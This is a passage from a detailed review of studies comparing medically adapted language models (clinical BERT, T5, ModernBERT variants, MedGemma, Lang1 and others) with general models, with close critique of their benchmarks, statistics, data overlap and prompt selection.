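| Relations between chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) | Research abstracts | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Patient conditions (Phenotype) | MIMIC-III notes | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Chest X-ray events | A Seattle hospital | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Social history | MTSamples, a public set of sample notes | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Names, dates and other identifiers | MIMIC-II nursing notes | 4.4 | 1.7 |

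The average gain was 4.2 points for the base model and 1.6 for the large one. The MedNLI gain in the 2023 T5 study also shrank from 3.7 to 2.3 points as the models grew. A larger general model can apparently make up for some missing medical pretraining. On Phenotype, the large ModernBERT scored 58.3 without medical adaptation, and the base medical model scored 58.1.

Five runs don't show that gains this small are real, and some of the test sets are tiny. The social history test has 55 items, and on it the base medical model outscored the large one, 58.5 to 57.1. Sounack and colleagues also chose the learning-rate schedule, and confirmed the masking rate, by comparing results on downstream tasks. If those results came from the same test sets, this tuning would favour their own model.

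Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, retested the base model alongside a rival they had built, using 11 English tasks and five seeds. BioClinical ModernBERT averaged 77.0, the same as BiomedBERT, which Gu and colleagues pretrained on PubMed abstracts. Grouping the tasks by type of text shows a clear pattern that the averages hide.

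| Model | Four tasks on patient notes | Seven tasks on research literature | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (general) | 68.5 | 78.6 | 74.9 |
| BiomedBERT | 69.0 | 81.5 | 77.0 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT | 73.3 | 79.2 | 77.0 |

Each medical model did best on the kind of text that dominated the last stage of its pretraining. BioClinical ModernBERT's first stage mixed research articles and notes, and its second used clinical text alone. But part of its lead on notes is due to input length, because BiomedBERT can process only 512 tokens at a time and Phenotype notes are often much longer.

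The comparison with the general model, ModernBERT, is not a fully independent check. On the five tasks the two studies share, ModernBERT's scores are identical to the first decimal, while BioClinical ModernBERT's differ by up to 2.6 points. Touchent and de la Clergerie probably copied ModernBERT's scores from the earlier paper and reran BioClinical ModernBERT, so the gaps between the two models may partly reflect differences in fine-tuning.

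The medical model tied again in June 2026. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well models find medical terms in consultation notes, using a private dataset from Doctolib, a French company that runs an appointment service. Over three seeds, BioClinical ModernBERT scored 78.74 and Touchent and de la Clergerie's ModernBERT-bio scored 78.67. Based on the spread between seeds, the interval for the difference is about −1.1 to 1.2 points, which does not account for uncertainty from the choice of test notes.

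BioClinical ModernBERT and ModernBERT-bio are English models that were tested here on French notes, so the result is weak evidence of how they would compare on English notes. It didn't even carry over to other French text. On a public test set of drug leaflets, Huang and colleagues measured 44.7 for BioClinical ModernBERT and 56.8 for ModernBERT-bio.

### Pretraining and testing on the same hospital's notes

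All three clinical tasks in the T5 studies use notes from the same Boston database that the notes-only T5 trained on. The model may do better on these tasks because it learned how the hospital's staff write, which would also help with later notes from the same wards. Or it may have memorized parts of the test notes, which would not help with new patients.

A hospital that pretrains a model on its own notes benefits from doing so, and tests on those notes are a reasonable guide to how well the model will work there. A hospital elsewhere that downloads the Boston model may not benefit. Li and colleagues suggested that the T5 model pretrained only on notes might have led because it overfit to the Boston notes. Clinical T5 models did worse when they tested them on other clinical domains, and Li and colleagues concluded that these models offer only marginal improvements over existing ones.

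Sounack and colleagues drew on 20 datasets to give BioClinical ModernBERT more varied clinical text, but MIMIC still supplied over 95 percent of it. Their Phenotype test uses MIMIC-III notes and their social history test uses MTSamples, and the pretraining text included both collections. The base model gained only 1.1 points on the chest X-ray sentences, which come from a hospital whose notes were not in the pretraining text.

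The general model already scored 94.0 on the X-ray sentences and had little room to improve, so the small gain there may not be a sign of overlap. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the general model's score and 100 was closed by medical pretraining. It closed 18 percent of the gap on the X-ray sentences, 19 percent on Phenotype, 20 percent on identifiers, 12 percent on social history and 4 percent on ChemProt. By this measure, the gain on the X-ray sentences, which came from an outside hospital, was within two percentage points of the largest.

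Two further comparisons suggest that overlap explains little of the Phenotype gain:

- Touchent and de la Clergerie pretrained one pair of models without any MIMIC notes and another pair with a corpus that was one-fifth MIMIC-III. The first pair scored 61.3 and 61.0 on Phenotype, the second 61.6 and 61.9. The second corpus was also five times as large, so even this small improvement may not come from the Boston notes.
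- In the tests by Sounack and colleagues, Alsentzer and colleagues' clinical BERT, which is BioBERT with extra training on MIMIC-III notes, scored 25.8 on Phenotype and BioBERT itself 26.6. Both read only the first 512 tokens of a note, which may have hidden a benefit, but the extra training gained at most 0.1 points on the other four tasks and lost 1.2 on ChemProt.

The T5 models, which went through the same notes more than 15 times in pretraining, could still have benefited from overlap. A direct test would be to remove the test notes from the pretraining text, retrain the models and compare the results.

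Overlap between pretraining and test data can also affect later studies. The 20 clinical datasets used to pretrain BioClinical ModernBERT include 14,047 items from MedNLI, which has 14,049 pairs. Sounack and colleagues didn't test on MedNLI, but anyone who does will be testing the model on sentences it was pretrained on.

Pretraining on the Boston notes may hurt on some tasks. To protect patients, MIMIC has generic tags in place of names and dates, so a model that trains on it rarely sees a real name in a note. Clinical ModernBERT, another team's adaptation that used MIMIC-IV notes, scored 44.4 at finding identifiers, while the general ModernBERT scored 78.3. The tags can't be the whole explanation, because Clinical-Longformer also trained on MIMIC notes and scored 82.3. Sounack and colleagues included datasets with realistic invented names instead of tags in their pretraining data, and their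 base model scored 82.7.

### French, Spanish and Japanese

Medical text is scarcer in languages other than English, so medical models in those languages often have much smaller pretraining corpora than general models. Labrak and colleagues used DrBenchmark, the French collection of 20 tasks, to compare eight models: three general French models, three French biomedical models, one multilingual model and BiomedBERT. They averaged four runs per model and compared the averages with t-tests. No model was best on all tasks, and general models were sometimes still competitive.

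Those t-tests account only for variation between training runs. The benchmark's smallest test has 10 items, so a model can lead in all four runs because it handles one item well.

To make up for the shortage of French text, Knafou, Mottin and colleagues (2025), in *TransBERT*, used a translation model to turn 22 million English research abstracts into French. The resulting corpus has 5.25 billion words, about five times as many as the corpus behind DrBERT, an earlier French medical model. They pretrained TransBERT from scratch on the translations and compared it with DrBERT and with CamemBERT, a general French model. TransBERT led on 10 of 15 datasets, and four of those leads were significant.

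Coming first on 10 of 15 datasets is unlikely to be luck. If three equally good models were compared on 15 independent datasets, a given model would come first on 10 or more about 1 percent of the time. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical text, because TransBERT processed about 13 times as many training sequences as DrBERT. Knafou and colleagues also left out CamemBERT-bio, a version of CamemBERT with further medical pretraining, to imitate the situation of languages that have no good general model to start from.

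Huang and colleagues included TransBERT in their comparison. They tuned the fine-tuning settings separately for each model and dropped DrBenchmark's noisier tasks, which left seven of the 20. Even then, the standard deviation between runs on DiaMed was between two and five points for several models. They rescaled each task so that the worst model got 0 and the best 100, then averaged the results across tasks. TransBERT scored 93.9, CamemBERT-bio 80.8 and DrBERT 65.1, so TransBERT kept its lead over earlier French medical models when another team tested it.

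That result did not carry over to the private consultation notes, where TransBERT scored 77.7, CamemBERT 78.4 and ModernCamemBERT, a newer general model, 78.6. The best medical model, which Huang and colleagues built themselves, scored 79.4. Its 0.8-point lead over the best general model has a p-value of about 0.07, based on the three seeds alone and not corrected for the 11 models compared.

The cleanest French evidence comes from Touchent and de la Clergerie, who continued pretraining one general model, ModernCamemBERT, on French medical text with the standard gap-filling method and changed nothing else. Across eight tasks and nine seeds, the average score rose from 56.7 to 58.9, with gains on seven tasks. The largest gain was 7.0 points on DiaMed, but chance may account for some of it, because a larger version of the same medical model scored 2.2 points lower on that task than the smaller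 one.

In the same table, ModernCamemBERT, a newer general model that reads 8,192 tokens at a time, outscored DrBERT by an average of 6.6 points and CamemBERT-bio by 18.4. Both medical models cut off long documents at 512 tokens. On the two tasks with short texts, CamemBERT-bio beat ModernCamemBERT by 2.8 and 5.5 points. A study that compares an old medical model with a new general one, or the reverse, therefore measures the effect of the design's age as well as the effect of medical text.

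In Spanish, a comparison of more than 3,000 fine-tuned models found that the best one had no medical adaptation. Tsukiji, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) describe the result more broadly in *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, saying that the adapted models did worse than general or multilingual ones. The comparison covered only the medical models available at the time. Researchers later built RigoBERTa Clinical by continuing the pretraining of a strong general Spanish model on clinical text, and reported that it outperformed earlier models. As in French, the starting model seems to matter as much as the medical text.

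Tsukiji and colleagues compared models on about 20,000 Japanese case reports in which nurses had marked the phrases that matter for a diagnosis. They tested each model with five-fold cross-validation. Each fold used different test reports, so the spread between folds, unlike the spread in the T5 study, includes some of the variation from the choice of test examples.

| Model | Pretraining text | F1 | Standard deviation across folds |
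|---|---|---|---|
| JMedDeBERTa(s) | 0.56 GB medical | 75.8 | 0.2 |
| JMedDeBERTa(c) | 362 GB general, then 0.56 GB medical | 75.7 | 0.4 |
| JMedRoBERTa | 1.8 GB medical | 75.6 | 0.3 |
| DeBERTaV2-base | 362 GB general and financial | 75.5 | 0.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 75 GB general | 74.8 | 0.3 |

The second and fourth rows show that continued medical pretraining of the same model raised its score by 0.2 points. Treating the two models' scores as unrelated and accounting for the overlap between training folds gives an interval of about 1.5 points either side. A gain of more than two points is therefore unlikely on this task, a much firmer conclusion than most small clinical tests allow. Tsukiji and colleagues call the top models comparable partly because they reviewed a sample of cases and corrected the labels in 4 percent of the sample.

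The first row is more favourable to medical text. A model pretrained only on half a gigabyte of hospital documents and textbooks matched one trained on several hundred times as much text.

They repeated the test on a public set of 100 documents with 810 disease names. The general DeBERTaV2-base had the highest score, 79.4, and both JMedDeBERTa models scored 78.8. The standard deviations were 1.6 to 2.7 points, so this result shows neither that general pretraining is better nor that the models are equal.

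### Patients' own words

Clinical models do not always help when patients write the text. In *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026) built a system to spot reasons why people with HIV might miss their medication. It assigns each sentence from chatbot conversations and interviews to one of seven kinds of barrier, such as side effects or money problems, or to none. They fine-tuned general and clinical models of the same size and design, then tested them on 1,380 held-out sentences and on 1,000 items from online forums and a Quebec question service. The table shows macro-F1 for the type of barrier, with 95 percent intervals.

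| Model | Held-out sentences | Forums and question service |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (general) | 85 (82 to 87) | 64 (61 to 67) |
| BioBERT | 81 (78 to 84) | 65 (62 to 68) |
| Alsentzer and colleagues' clinical BERT | 83 (80 to 85) | 63 (60 to 67) |
| FLAN-T5-Base (general) | 83 (80 to 86) | 68 (64 to 70) |
| Clinical-T5-Base | 77 (73 to 80) | 58 (55 to 62) |
| FLAN-T5-Large (general) | 83 (80 to 86) | 68 (65 to 72) |
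| Clinical-T5-Large | 72 (69 to 76) | 55 (52 to 59) |

Ma and colleagues report that the general models beat the clinical ones significantly on the held-out sentences, with p below 0.001 for every pair. Those p-values can't support the claim because they come from a rank test that seems to have treated 300 bootstrap scores per model as independent data, the problem described earlier for the seizure study. On the forum data, the same test gives p below 0.001 for BioBERT's lead over BERT, although the lead is one point and the two models' intervals overlap almost completely.

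The intervals are more useful and support part of the claim. FLAN-T5-Large beat Clinical-T5-Large by 11 points on one test and 13 on the other, and the intervals don't overlap on either. The smaller pair also differs clearly on the forum data. The BERT results are much less certain. BERT beat BioBERT by four points on the held-out sentences but trailed it by one point on the forum data.

The intervals are probably too narrow. Ma and colleagues split and resampled their data by sentence, but 6,185 of the 13,780 sentences came from 27 interviews. Sentences from one person can therefore appear in both training and test data, and the test sentences are not independent. The label for money problems has only 14 test sentences but counts for an eighth of the score. The intervals also don't include variation between training runs.

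A gap of 11 to 13 points is too large for these faults to explain easily, and the choice of text probably matters. Li and colleagues found that FLAN-T5 and the notes-only T5 performed similarly on Boston hospital notes. But patients write in everyday language, and the clinical T5's pretraining text contained little of it. The fine-tuning method may also have contributed, since for the large models Ma and colleagues trained only 4.7 million added weights and left the other 760 million or so unchanged.

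The two clinical BERT models stayed closer to general BERT, probably because they began as that model and continued training on medical text, so their pretraining included ordinary English. The clinical T5 began from random weights. Pretraining from scratch on notes gave the best scores on the Boston tasks in 2023, but the same kind of model fell well behind on research abstracts and patients' messages. Continued pretraining looks safer for a hospital that processes several kinds of text, although no study here directly compared the two methods on patients' messages.

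## Do medically adapted large language models beat the models they were built from?

Medical models trained on public text usually do not beat the general models they were built from (their base models) when users only prompt them. In the most careful comparison, ten medical models beat their own base models in a minority of tests. After fine-tuning, they gained about 1.6 points on exam-style questions and showed no clear gain on clinical notes. Results from 2026 are more favourable to medical training, especially for a model trained on hospital notes, but only some of them compare a model with its own base.

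### What prompting changes

Researchers had to fine-tune most of the models in the previous section before testing them. A large language model, which usually has billions of weights, can attempt a task without fine-tuning. The user writes a prompt with instructions and a question, and the model writes an answer. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instructions and the question, while a few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples, usually three in the results below.

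Skipping fine-tuning removes the variation in scores that comes from its random seed, and a model that always picks the most probable next word gives essentially the same answer each time. But the score can still change with arbitrary choices in the prompt, such as the punctuation, the layout of the answer options and the examples.

Changing only the order of the answer options can change a model's score. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran most of their multiple-choice tests three times and shuffled the options in two of the runs. On M-ARC, a set of 100 questions, the best and worst runs of xAI's Grok 4 were 11 points apart. When the order stayed the same, the range was 2 points. The range also fell from 5 points to 3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and from 5 to 2 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These ranges are rough because each comes from a few runs.

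A prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Developers often try many prompts while building a medical model, then test the general model with the one they settled on. This is like reporting the best of several training runs for their own model and a single run for the competitor.

### Ten medical models against their own bases

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with the models they were built from on questions about medical knowledge. The extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), covers ten medical models and adds clinical notes and fine-tuning. Each medical model has the same design and size as its base model, so the two differ only in medical training.

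| Medical model | Base model | Main text added |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B and 70B | Llama-2-7B and 70B | Research articles, clinical guidelines |
| Clinical-Camel-70B | Llama-2-70B | Conversations, research articles, exam questions |
| Med42-v1-70B | Llama-2-70B | Exam questions, flashcards, general question-and-answer text |
| Med42-v2-8B and 70B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 70B-Instruct | Exam questions, flashcards, medical instructions |
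| OpenBioLLM-8B and 70B | Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Undisclosed |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Research articles |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Research articles |

The number in each model's name is its weight count in billions. None of the disclosed sources is a collection of hospital notes, so the study tests adaptation to public medical text.

Thirteen of the datasets test medical knowledge, mostly with exam questions. Eight others use clinical notes, including MedNLI, four tasks of spotting a disease in a discharge summary, and two of working out what an abbreviation means. Jeong and colleagues report 22 text datasets but list only 21, even counting two versions of the exam set MedQA separately.

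They chose a prompt for each model and dataset as follows:

1. Draw ten prompt formats at random from a set that varies headings, capitals, punctuation and spacing, and add one written by hand.
2. Draw ten sets of three solved examples from the training data.
3. Score the model on up to 500 validation questions with each of the 110 combinations.
4. Use the best combination on the test set.

For zero-shot prompts, the search covered only the 11 formats. If a medical model's developers had published a full format for such questions, the search kept that format and varied only the examples. A difference between models counted as a win or a loss if its 95 percent interval, computed from 10,000 paired bootstrap samples of the test questions, excluded zero, and as a tie otherwise.

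Earlier work was much less strict. Jeong and colleagues reviewed the publications behind nine medical models or model families, two of which also process images. Six compared the medical model with its base model, and two partly accounted for the choice of prompt. None tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

### Results without fine-tuning

The table shows how often the medical model won, tied or lost. In the first four rows, the models wrote their answers freely. In the last four, Jeong and colleagues allowed only the letters of the answer options and took the most probable letter as the answer. The number of comparisons depends on which models and datasets they left out.

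| Questions | Solved examples | Comparisons | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, free answers | 0 | 89 | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge, free answers | 3 | 89 | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, free answers | 0 | 75 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, free answers | 3 | 30 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Medical knowledge, letters only | 0 | 89 | 16.9 | 68.5 | 14.6 |
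| Medical knowledge, letters only | 3 | 89 | 11.2 | 74.2 | 14.6 |
| Clinical notes, letters only | 0 | 75 | 34.7 | 37.3 | 28.0 |
| Clinical notes, letters only | 3 | 30 | 33.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 |

The medical models show no general advantage with either answer format, but the high loss rates in the first four rows overstate how much medical training hurt. Many losses on medical knowledge disappeared when the models could answer only with a letter. BioMedGPT-LM accounts for 11 of the 31 zero-shot losses with free answers, and its zero-shot loss rate fell from 84.6 to 7.7 percent when it had to choose a letter. On clinical notes it often refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. A hospital would want to know about such failures, but they are weak evidence of how much medicine the model knows.

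The same problem can produce wins. Clinical-Camel and Med42-v1 account for 13 of the 21 zero-shot wins on clinical notes with free answers. Both were built from Llama-2-70B, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions, while the text used to train them further included conversations or questions with answers. Jeong and colleagues warn that the two models' gains may be overestimates for this reason. When prompts included three solved examples to show the base model what an answer looks like, Clinical-Camel won on none of the three note datasets and lost on two, but Med42-v1 still won on two.

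The 56.7 percent loss rate on notes comes from only three datasets, because full-length notes left no room for examples in most models' input. Two of these datasets test abbreviations. The result therefore covers only short snippets of notes and doesn't show how well the models read a whole discharge summary.

BioMistral was the only medical model to win more comparisons than it lost on medical knowledge both with and without examples. It won 4 of 13 without examples and 6 with them, and lost none. Its accuracy was still fairly low because its base model was weak.

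### What one prompt for both models would have shown

Jeong and colleagues repeated the comparison but gave both models the prompt chosen for the medical one. In the three-example tests on 11 knowledge datasets, Clinical-Camel had lost to Llama-2-70B on four and won on none when each model had its own prompt. When both used Clinical-Camel's prompt, it won on six and lost on none.

On one of the exam sets, the prompts that worked best for Clinical-Camel and Llama-2-70B looked almost the same. Clinical-Camel did best when the word "Question" had double asterisks on each side and an equals sign after it, while Llama-2-70B did best when three hash signs came before the word and a colon came after it. The instructions were identical, although the solved examples could differ.

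They also removed the significance test, so the model with the higher score always won. With both changes, the zero-shot win rate rose from 9.0 to 74.2 percent on medical knowledge and from 28.0 to 60.0 percent on clinical notes. Without the test, two equally good models would each win about half of the comparisons, so 60 percent only slightly favours the medical models. The 74.2 percent is well above half, and a reader could easily have taken it as proof that medical training works.

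Prompts also make published scores hard to check. Jeong and colleagues could not reliably reproduce Meditron's scores using the prompt format in its published code, so they searched for a better format for that model too.

### Results after fine-tuning

Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned both models in each pair with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. For each model and dataset, they tried 15 combinations of learning rate and number of added weights and kept the one with the lowest validation error.

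| Questions | Comparisons | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 26 | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes | 75 | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

On medical knowledge, the medical models scored an average of 1.6 points higher than their base models. They won 14 comparisons and lost none, although a hospital might not notice so small a gain. On clinical notes, they won 5 comparisons and lost 2. If no medical model differed from its base, chance alone would produce about two wins and two losses in 75 comparisons.

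The paper reports no repeated runs with different seeds. Each result comes from one selected model, and the bootstrap intervals account only for the choice of test questions. If scores varied across seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, nearly as large as the average gain. But chance differences between runs would produce losses about as often as wins, so they are unlikely to explain 14 wins and no losses.

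That score is weaker evidence than 14 independent wins would be, because the two versions of MedQA contain the same questions, one with four answer options and the other with five. OpenBioLLM's developers have not disclosed its training text, which could include some of the benchmark questions. For each dataset, Jeong and colleagues left out the models they knew had been trained on it.

The ties on clinical notes are informative for only some datasets. If exactly one of the two models is right on 5 percent of test items, the minimum detectable difference is about 3.3 points on the four disease-spotting sets, which have 334 to 358 test notes each, so a gain of 1.6 points would usually go unnoticed. On the three larger sets, which have 1,422 to 3,458 items, the minimum is between 1.1 and 1.7 points. There were only seven wins and losses in total, so at least 23 of the 30 comparisons on the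 larger sets were ties. It is therefore unlikely that most medical models gain 1.6 points on MedNLI and the abbreviation tasks, but a gain of that size remains possible on longer notes.

### How much the ties and losses can show

Nine of the 13 knowledge datasets are subjects from MMLU, a general exam collection, with 100 to 310 test questions each. They supply 63 of the 89 comparisons in each row for medical knowledge. If a medical model and its base disagree on 20 percent of questions, the minimum detectable difference is 12 percentage points on the smallest of these sets and 7 on the largest, so many of the ties could hide a gain or loss of several points. Pooling the nine subjects into a single test of 1,871 questions would have lowered the minimum detectable difference to about 3 points.

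The win rates may also be too high, because Jeong and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests. They point out that a correction would leave fewer significant differences. It would turn some wins and some losses into ties, so it could not support the claim that medical models are generally better. Their bootstrap also finds significance too easily when two models rarely disagree. On a set of 100 questions, it would count a win if the medical model got four questions right that its base model missed and the reverse never happened, although McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.125 for that split.

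The prompt search is unreliable on the same nine subjects because they have only 11 to 33 validation questions. Each question is worth 3 to 9 percentage points, so which of the 110 prompts scores best depends partly on luck. The bootstrap treats the chosen prompt as fixed, so its interval leaves out this variation, just as tests on a single training run leave out seed variance. A lucky prompt for one model and an unlucky one for the other could produce a win or a loss unrelated to medical training. Scoring each model with several good prompts, and resampling the prompts together with the questions, would include this variation in the interval.

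Faulty questions add more noise. Warner and colleagues had a practising physician review samples from four medical question sets, including three that Jeong and colleagues used. Some MedQA questions refer to a missing photograph, and one question in MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams, has only the letters A to D where its answer options should be. These questions shrink the measured gap between an adapted model and the model it was built from, because neither can do better than guess on them.

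The base models date from 2023 and 2024, and medical training might help newer ones more or less. Models fine-tuned from Llama 3 (2024) won 3 of 8 knowledge comparisons, and those fine-tuned from older models won 11 of 18. This fits the idea that better general models gain less from medical training, but there are too few comparisons to establish it. The study also covers only questions with a fixed set of answers, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that medical models might do better at writing advice or discharge instructions.

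Two medical models that also read images were compared with the models they were built from on eight sets of image questions. With no worked examples in the prompt, 75.0 percent of the comparisons were ties. Five of the eight sets have only 25 test questions, so most of these ties are almost no evidence of whether the medical models are better.

### Newer comparisons

Three studies from 2026 reached partly different conclusions. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models on 30 open medical benchmarks. *MedMeta*, by Ha, Favre and Portet, tested models on writing the conclusions of published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, introduced Lang1, a family of models trained on a hospital system's notes. The table shows their main comparisons.

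| Models compared | Was the rival its own base? | Test data | Gap | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 19 benchmarks of 100 to 12,800 items | 0.041 in average win rate | None reported |
| MedGemma 27B and Gemma 27B, without source documents | Yes | 81 meta-analyses | 0.40 on a scale of 0 to 5 | 0.13 to 0.68 |
| The same pair, with all the source documents | Yes | 81 meta-analyses | 0.14 on a scale of 0 to 5 | −0.00 to 0.28 |
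| Lang1-1B and Llama 3.2 1B, both fine-tuned | No | Five prediction tasks on 2024 hospital notes | 12.8 points of AUC | The two models' intervals do not overlap |
| Lang1-1B and a 70-billion-weight Llama, both fine-tuned | No | The same five tasks | 4.7 points of AUC | The two models' intervals do not overlap |

The intervals for the meta-analyses follow from the published paired t-tests.

MedGemma is Google's medical version of its general model Gemma. On the 19 Medmarks benchmarks whose answers a program can check, MedGemma had a higher average win rate than Gemma at both sizes tested, 27 billion and 4 billion weights. Warner and colleagues report that the gains held on most datasets, and that another medical model, AntAngelMed, similarly beat its base, Ling Flash 2.0.

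A model's win rate in this study is the share of all the other models that it outscores on a dataset, as a weighted average over the datasets. Differences too small to trust still count as wins and, like the ranks in a Friedman test, the win rate ignores the size of a lead. MedGemma's 0.041 advantage means that it outscored about three more of the roughly 70 other configurations on an average dataset. A small difference in accuracy could be enough for that if many models have similar scores. The weights depend on the logarithm of the dataset's size, so M-ARC, with 100 questions, counts about half as much as the largest benchmark, with 12,800.

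MedGemma and Gemma also ran with different settings. Warner and colleagues followed each developer's recommendations, so MedGemma always picked the most probable next word, whereas Gemma drew its words at random according to their probabilities. Random draws sometimes produce a less probable answer, so part of the gap may come from the settings. AntAngelMed and its base had similar settings, but the paper's figures for them are inconsistent. The main ranking lists win rates of 0.552 and 0.517, while a smaller table lists 0.489 and 0.487.

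The results for the two Baichuan models are also mixed. Baichuan-M2 beat its base, Qwen2.5, but unlike Qwen2.5 it writes out its reasoning before answering. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its base on the checkable benchmarks (0.598 to 0.603) and above it on the open-ended ones (0.568 to 0.516). Only 12 models took the open-ended tests, so that lead means Baichuan-M3 beat about half a rival more per benchmark, on average, than its base did.

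These results are some evidence that newer medical versions are better than their base models, but they are hard to compare with the earlier win, tie and loss rates. A paired interval for the accuracy gap on each dataset, with the same settings for both models, would show whether the two studies disagree.

In MedMeta, Ha and colleagues compared MedGemma with Gemma under several conditions. They had three large language models grade each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one, and used the average grade.

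| What the model received | MedGemma | Gemma | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the meta-analysis only | 1.80 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Title, with instructions to work in steps | 2.17 | 1.77 | 0.40 |
| Five retrieved abstracts per sub-question | 2.68 | 2.37 | 0.31 |
| Ten retrieved abstracts per sub-question | 2.46 | 2.31 | 0.15 |
| The abstracts of all the original studies | 2.72 | 2.58 | 0.14 |

The paper reports tests for a difference between the two models only for the second and last rows. The gap was significant without source documents (p = 0.004) and just missed significance with all of them (p = 0.054). The paper concludes that source documents largely neutralize the benefit of medical training.

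The data support a weaker claim. The interval for the last row still allows a gain of 0.28, twice the observed 0.14. The drop from 0.40 to 0.14 is also uncertain, with a p-value of about 0.09 if the two gaps are treated as independent. The gap was 0.31 when the models received five retrieved abstracts per sub-question, so supplying documents did not always remove it. People with biomedical training graded 20 of the meta-analyses and gave MedGemma higher average scores in both tested conditions, but neither difference was significant with so few cases.

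The choice of meta-analyses may also have reduced the gap. Ha and colleagues kept only those whose conclusions could be inferred from the abstracts, as judged by another language model. This makes sense for a test of summarizing, but it favours cases in which a model can rely on the documents and needs little medical knowledge of its own.

Jiang and colleagues pretrained Lang1 from random weights on 80 billion tokens of notes from NYU Langone Health and 627 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned it to predict five outcomes from a patient's note, which were readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay, the burden of chronic illness, and whether an insurer would refuse to pay. The test notes were from 2024, later than any of the pretraining notes.

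The version of Lang1 with 1 billion weights had an average AUC of 85.2. Llama 3.2 1B, a general model of the same size, reached 72.4 after fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned Llama with 70 billion weights reached 80.5. Jiang and colleagues prompted DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, without fine-tuning it, and it reached 72.5. DeepSeek R1 came close to Lang1 only on predicting death, where it scored 94.2 and Lang1 scored 95.9.

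Differences this large are unlikely to be due to the choice of test notes. The collection contains 668,331 notes, including the training data. Even a test set of 10,000 discharge notes, with 11 percent of the patients readmitted, would give an interval of about 1.7 points either side of an AUC of 77. The intervals come from resampling notes and leave out variation between training runs, but a gap of 12.8 points is much larger than that variation in most of the studies described earlier.

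The comparison does not isolate the effect of clinical notes, because Lang1 has no general base model. It differs from Llama 3.2 in its design and the web text it was trained on, as well as in the notes. The Llama with 70 billion weights was also at a disadvantage, because Jiang and colleagues trained only added weights in that model, to save memory, but trained all the weights of Lang1 and Llama 3.2.

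Other results suggest that the hospital notes did matter. Lang1 beat a version of Llama 3.2 1B that had continued pretraining on biomedical text at every amount of fine-tuning data, and it led by 17.9 points with only 100 labelled examples. NYUTron, an earlier BERT-style model that the same hospital system had pretrained on its notes, averaged only slightly below Lang1 even though it has 109 million weights, about a ninth as many.

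Pretraining on notes was not enough without fine-tuning. Lang1's predictions on the five tasks stayed close to random guessing throughout pretraining, so a hospital that only prompted such a model would have seen no benefit. Similarly, Jeong and colleagues found a consistent gain from medical text on exams only after fine-tuning.

Like the T5 models pretrained on Boston notes, Lang1 had an advantage in its main tests because the test data came from the hospital system that supplied its pretraining notes. Jiang and colleagues also tested it on predicting readmission in the MIMIC-III records from Boston, with about 7,900 test examples. It again beat Llama 3.2 1B, whether the fine-tuning examples came from Boston or New York, so at least part of its lead carried over to another hospital.
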